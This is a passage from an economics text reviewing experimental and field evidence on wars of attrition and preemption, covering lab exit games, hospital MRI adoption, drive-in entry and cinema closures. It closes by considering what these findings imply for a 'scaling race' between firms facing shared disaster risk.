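In contests of endurance, too, people have shown little tendency to wait longer than the theory predicts. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit, in which each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. In 16 sessions, 190 students played 20 rounds in changing pairs. That makes 1,900 contests, so the paper's figure of 3,800 apparently counts each one once per player.

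A firm took in 100 points a second while it shared the market and 400 once it was alone. Its cost per second was private, and each round had a 1% chance per second of ending. Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half.

In equilibrium, a firm with a cost of 300 should leave after 9 seconds with the narrower range and after 7 with the wider one. For a firm with a cost of 200, the times are 87 and 63 seconds. A firm with a cost below 100 makes money even in a shared market, so it never needs to leave. The chance of facing such a rival is about 2% with the narrower range and 14% with the wider one, so holding out is less attractive with the wider range.

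Oprea and colleagues analyzed the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out those that ended too soon to test the prediction:

- The firm with the higher cost left first in 76% of contests and the firm with the lower cost in 18%. The rest ended before either left.
- When the two costs were far apart, the less efficient firm left first almost every time.
- The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero.
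- Contests were shorter with the wider range of costs, as predicted.

It also made no significant difference whether students lost points by staying in the market or gave up points they could have earned outside it. People often react more strongly to a loss than to a missed gain, which would have made the students leave sooner when staying lost them points.

These results mostly concern firms that should exit fairly soon. Rounds ended at random and each contest stopped at the first exit, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most efficient third of firms, which should stay in longest.

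*Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) found that players gave way earlier than predicted. The 282 participants competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points, and each paid a private cost for every second of waiting. In the main comparison, that cost was between 2.2 and 4.4 points. In equilibrium, a player with a cost of 3.3 points waits up to 18 seconds, and one with a cost of 2.75 waits up to 42.

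When the contest ran in real time, players' limits averaged about 18% below the equilibrium. When players entered a limit at the start and the computer worked out the result, the shortfall was 8% and not statistically significant. The two versions are strategically equivalent, because in both, a player needs only to decide how long to hold out if the rival has not yet left.

Earlier experiments had given reason to expect the opposite, because in most studies of related contests, where even the winner pays its full bid, players spent more than the equilibrium amount. Hörisch and Kirchkamp checked whether repeated pairing had helped players cooperate to keep contests short, but changing partners after every round made no significant difference. In their model, players who dislike risk would give way earlier, but this alone does not explain why running the clock in real time mattered.

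As in the repeated trading experiment, people acted sooner when they watched the game unfold than when they chose a time beforehand. Acting sooner adds to the rush in a preemption game but reduces wasteful waiting in a war of attrition.

### Hospitals and drive-in cinemas

In real markets, a firm that adopts a technology or enters a market early may fear a rival or may expect a good profit. To separate these motives, researchers need a situation in which the two lead to different behavior, or a model they can use to estimate profits and then remove the strategic motive.

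In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) studied when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance scanners. He used differences in adoption dates, numbers of competitors and local demand to estimate a model of what a scanner earned and cost. He then used the model to simulate how hospitals would have behaved if competition had worked differently.

Schmidt-Dengler used simulations to separate two reasons why competition affects hospitals' adoption of scanners. One is business stealing, in which a scanner takes patients from other hospitals and so earns its owner more than it adds to the hospitals' combined profit. The other is preemption, in which a hospital adopts early to delay a rival's adoption. He found that competition substantially changed adoption dates and hospitals' payoffs, mostly through business stealing.

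This distinction matters for interpreting early adoption. A hospital may buy a scanner sooner because it has competitors, even if it does not expect its purchase to affect when they buy theirs.

Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, looked for preemption among American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. Their test relies on market size. Potential entrants can be fairly sure how few cinemas will eventually open in a small town and that several will open in a large one, so entering early is unlikely to change the final number in either. In a mid-sized town, however, an early entrant may discourage a rival from entering at all.

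Ordinary profitability should make early entry more common as towns get larger. Preemption should add to early entry in medium-sized towns, so researchers can look for it there. In Gil and colleagues' estimated model, strategic motives raise early entry by up to 50% in these towns.

Preemption thus appears to have had a strong effect among drive-ins and a weaker one among hospitals. One possible reason is that an early drive-in could keep a competitor out permanently, whereas a competing hospital was already in business and could buy a scanner later. The 50% figure is also a maximum for one group of markets, so it does not describe the average drive-in.

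### Cinemas that stayed open too long

While drive-ins were spreading, traditional American cinemas were closing, mainly because people were buying televisions. In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2013) studied 9,768 of these cinemas in 2,606 counties from 1949 to 1955. He extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit to more than two firms and used it to estimate how long rivalry had delayed closures.

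During the period, 9.5% of cinemas closed in counties that started with one cinema, 13.7% in counties that started with two and 15.1% in counties that started with three. These rates do not show whether rivalry delays exit or speeds it up, because cinemas that share a market also earn less, so more of them may need to close. Measuring the delay requires an estimate of when they would have closed if they had taken account of each other's profits.

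Takahashi's method uses three kinds of information:

1. Counties with only one cinema show how the spread of television affected closures where no cinema was trying to outlast another.
2. The number of cinemas in each county in 1949 helps to show how much competitors reduced each other's profits before demand collapsed.
3. With these estimates, the model predicts when cinemas would have closed if they had known each other's costs. Later closures indicate that cinemas were holding out in the hope that a rival would leave.

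He then compared the estimated closing dates with those that would have maximized the cinemas' combined profit. Strategic behavior delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years and cost the median county's cinemas 4.9% of their combined profits.

Uncertainty about rivals' costs caused only 3.7% of the delay, or about five weeks. The rest arose because a cinema that could still cover its own costs had no reason to close just to help its competitors. Most of the delay was therefore not a war of attrition in the narrow sense, in which firms lose money while each waits for the other to leave.

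Falling demand kept such contests short because waiting became more expensive and the prize smaller each year. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with constant demand, the delay due to uncertainty rose from about five weeks to more than a year. In the actual markets, the delay was longest where only two cinemas competed, at about eight weeks.

These figures depend heavily on the model. Takahashi knew only the year in which a cinema closed, so he could not observe a delay of five weeks directly. Fewer than one in five cinemas closed during the period, and in the model, all cinemas in a county are alike except for their hidden costs. Closures also tended to cluster in time, which fits a war of attrition but could equally reflect a local fall in demand that is missing from the data.

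### Bearing on the scaling race

None of these studies tests a race like Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a shared disaster can strike until both firms halt. Some experiments did include the risk that a project would disappear before anyone invested, or that a round of the exit game would end at any second. But players could not affect these risks, and a round of the exit game was just as likely to end after a firm had left. The results therefore cannot show whether people would halt sooner to end a danger, or whether they would stop by the ceiling.

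The experiments bear on part of the reasoning behind the ceiling, which is that a firm that halts there must expect its rival to notice and follow. In the trading experiment with visible sales, the other traders did follow quickly, but they were competing for the last two places at a high price. A firm in the scaling race would instead follow because it no longer found further progress worth the danger.

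The proof of the ceiling also works backward from what the last firm would do, and people do not always reason this way. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman studied groups of three in which somebody had to volunteer for a costly task and everyone knew everyone else's costs. Subgame perfection predicts that one particular player will volunteer at once. Oprea and colleagues report that this player volunteered only 41% of the time. Brunnermeier and Morgan point to similar failures in centipede games, in which players take turns deciding whether to end a game with growing stakes.

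With two firms, the scaling race requires only a few steps of backward reasoning, so these failures may matter less than they would in a race among ten. But a firm that doubts its rival's reasoning would still find halting less attractive.

Laboratory subjects also differ from firms in experience. The students whose behavior closely fit theory in the exit game had already played ten rounds, and Brunnermeier and Morgan set aside the first 20 rounds of their experiment because choices varied so much. Firms in a race that may end in disaster cannot practice in this way, so they may behave more like beginners.

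The cinema study offers the closest parallel to the firms' own losses from the scaling race. Most of the delay in closing came from each cinema's disregard for its competitors' profits, and the same disregard among firms puts the ceiling of the scaling race later than the best common halting date. The size of the loss does not carry over, because a cinema that stayed open too long only reduced its rivals' income, whereas a shared disaster would put the firms' survival at risk.

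It is also unclear whether the tendency to act sooner in real time would make firms halt earlier. In the contest for a prize, players watched their costs rise every second. A firm that keeps scaling sees its profits grow until disaster strikes, and seeing this in real time might encourage it to continue. A direct test would need to give players a growing income and a shared risk that ends only when both have stopped.
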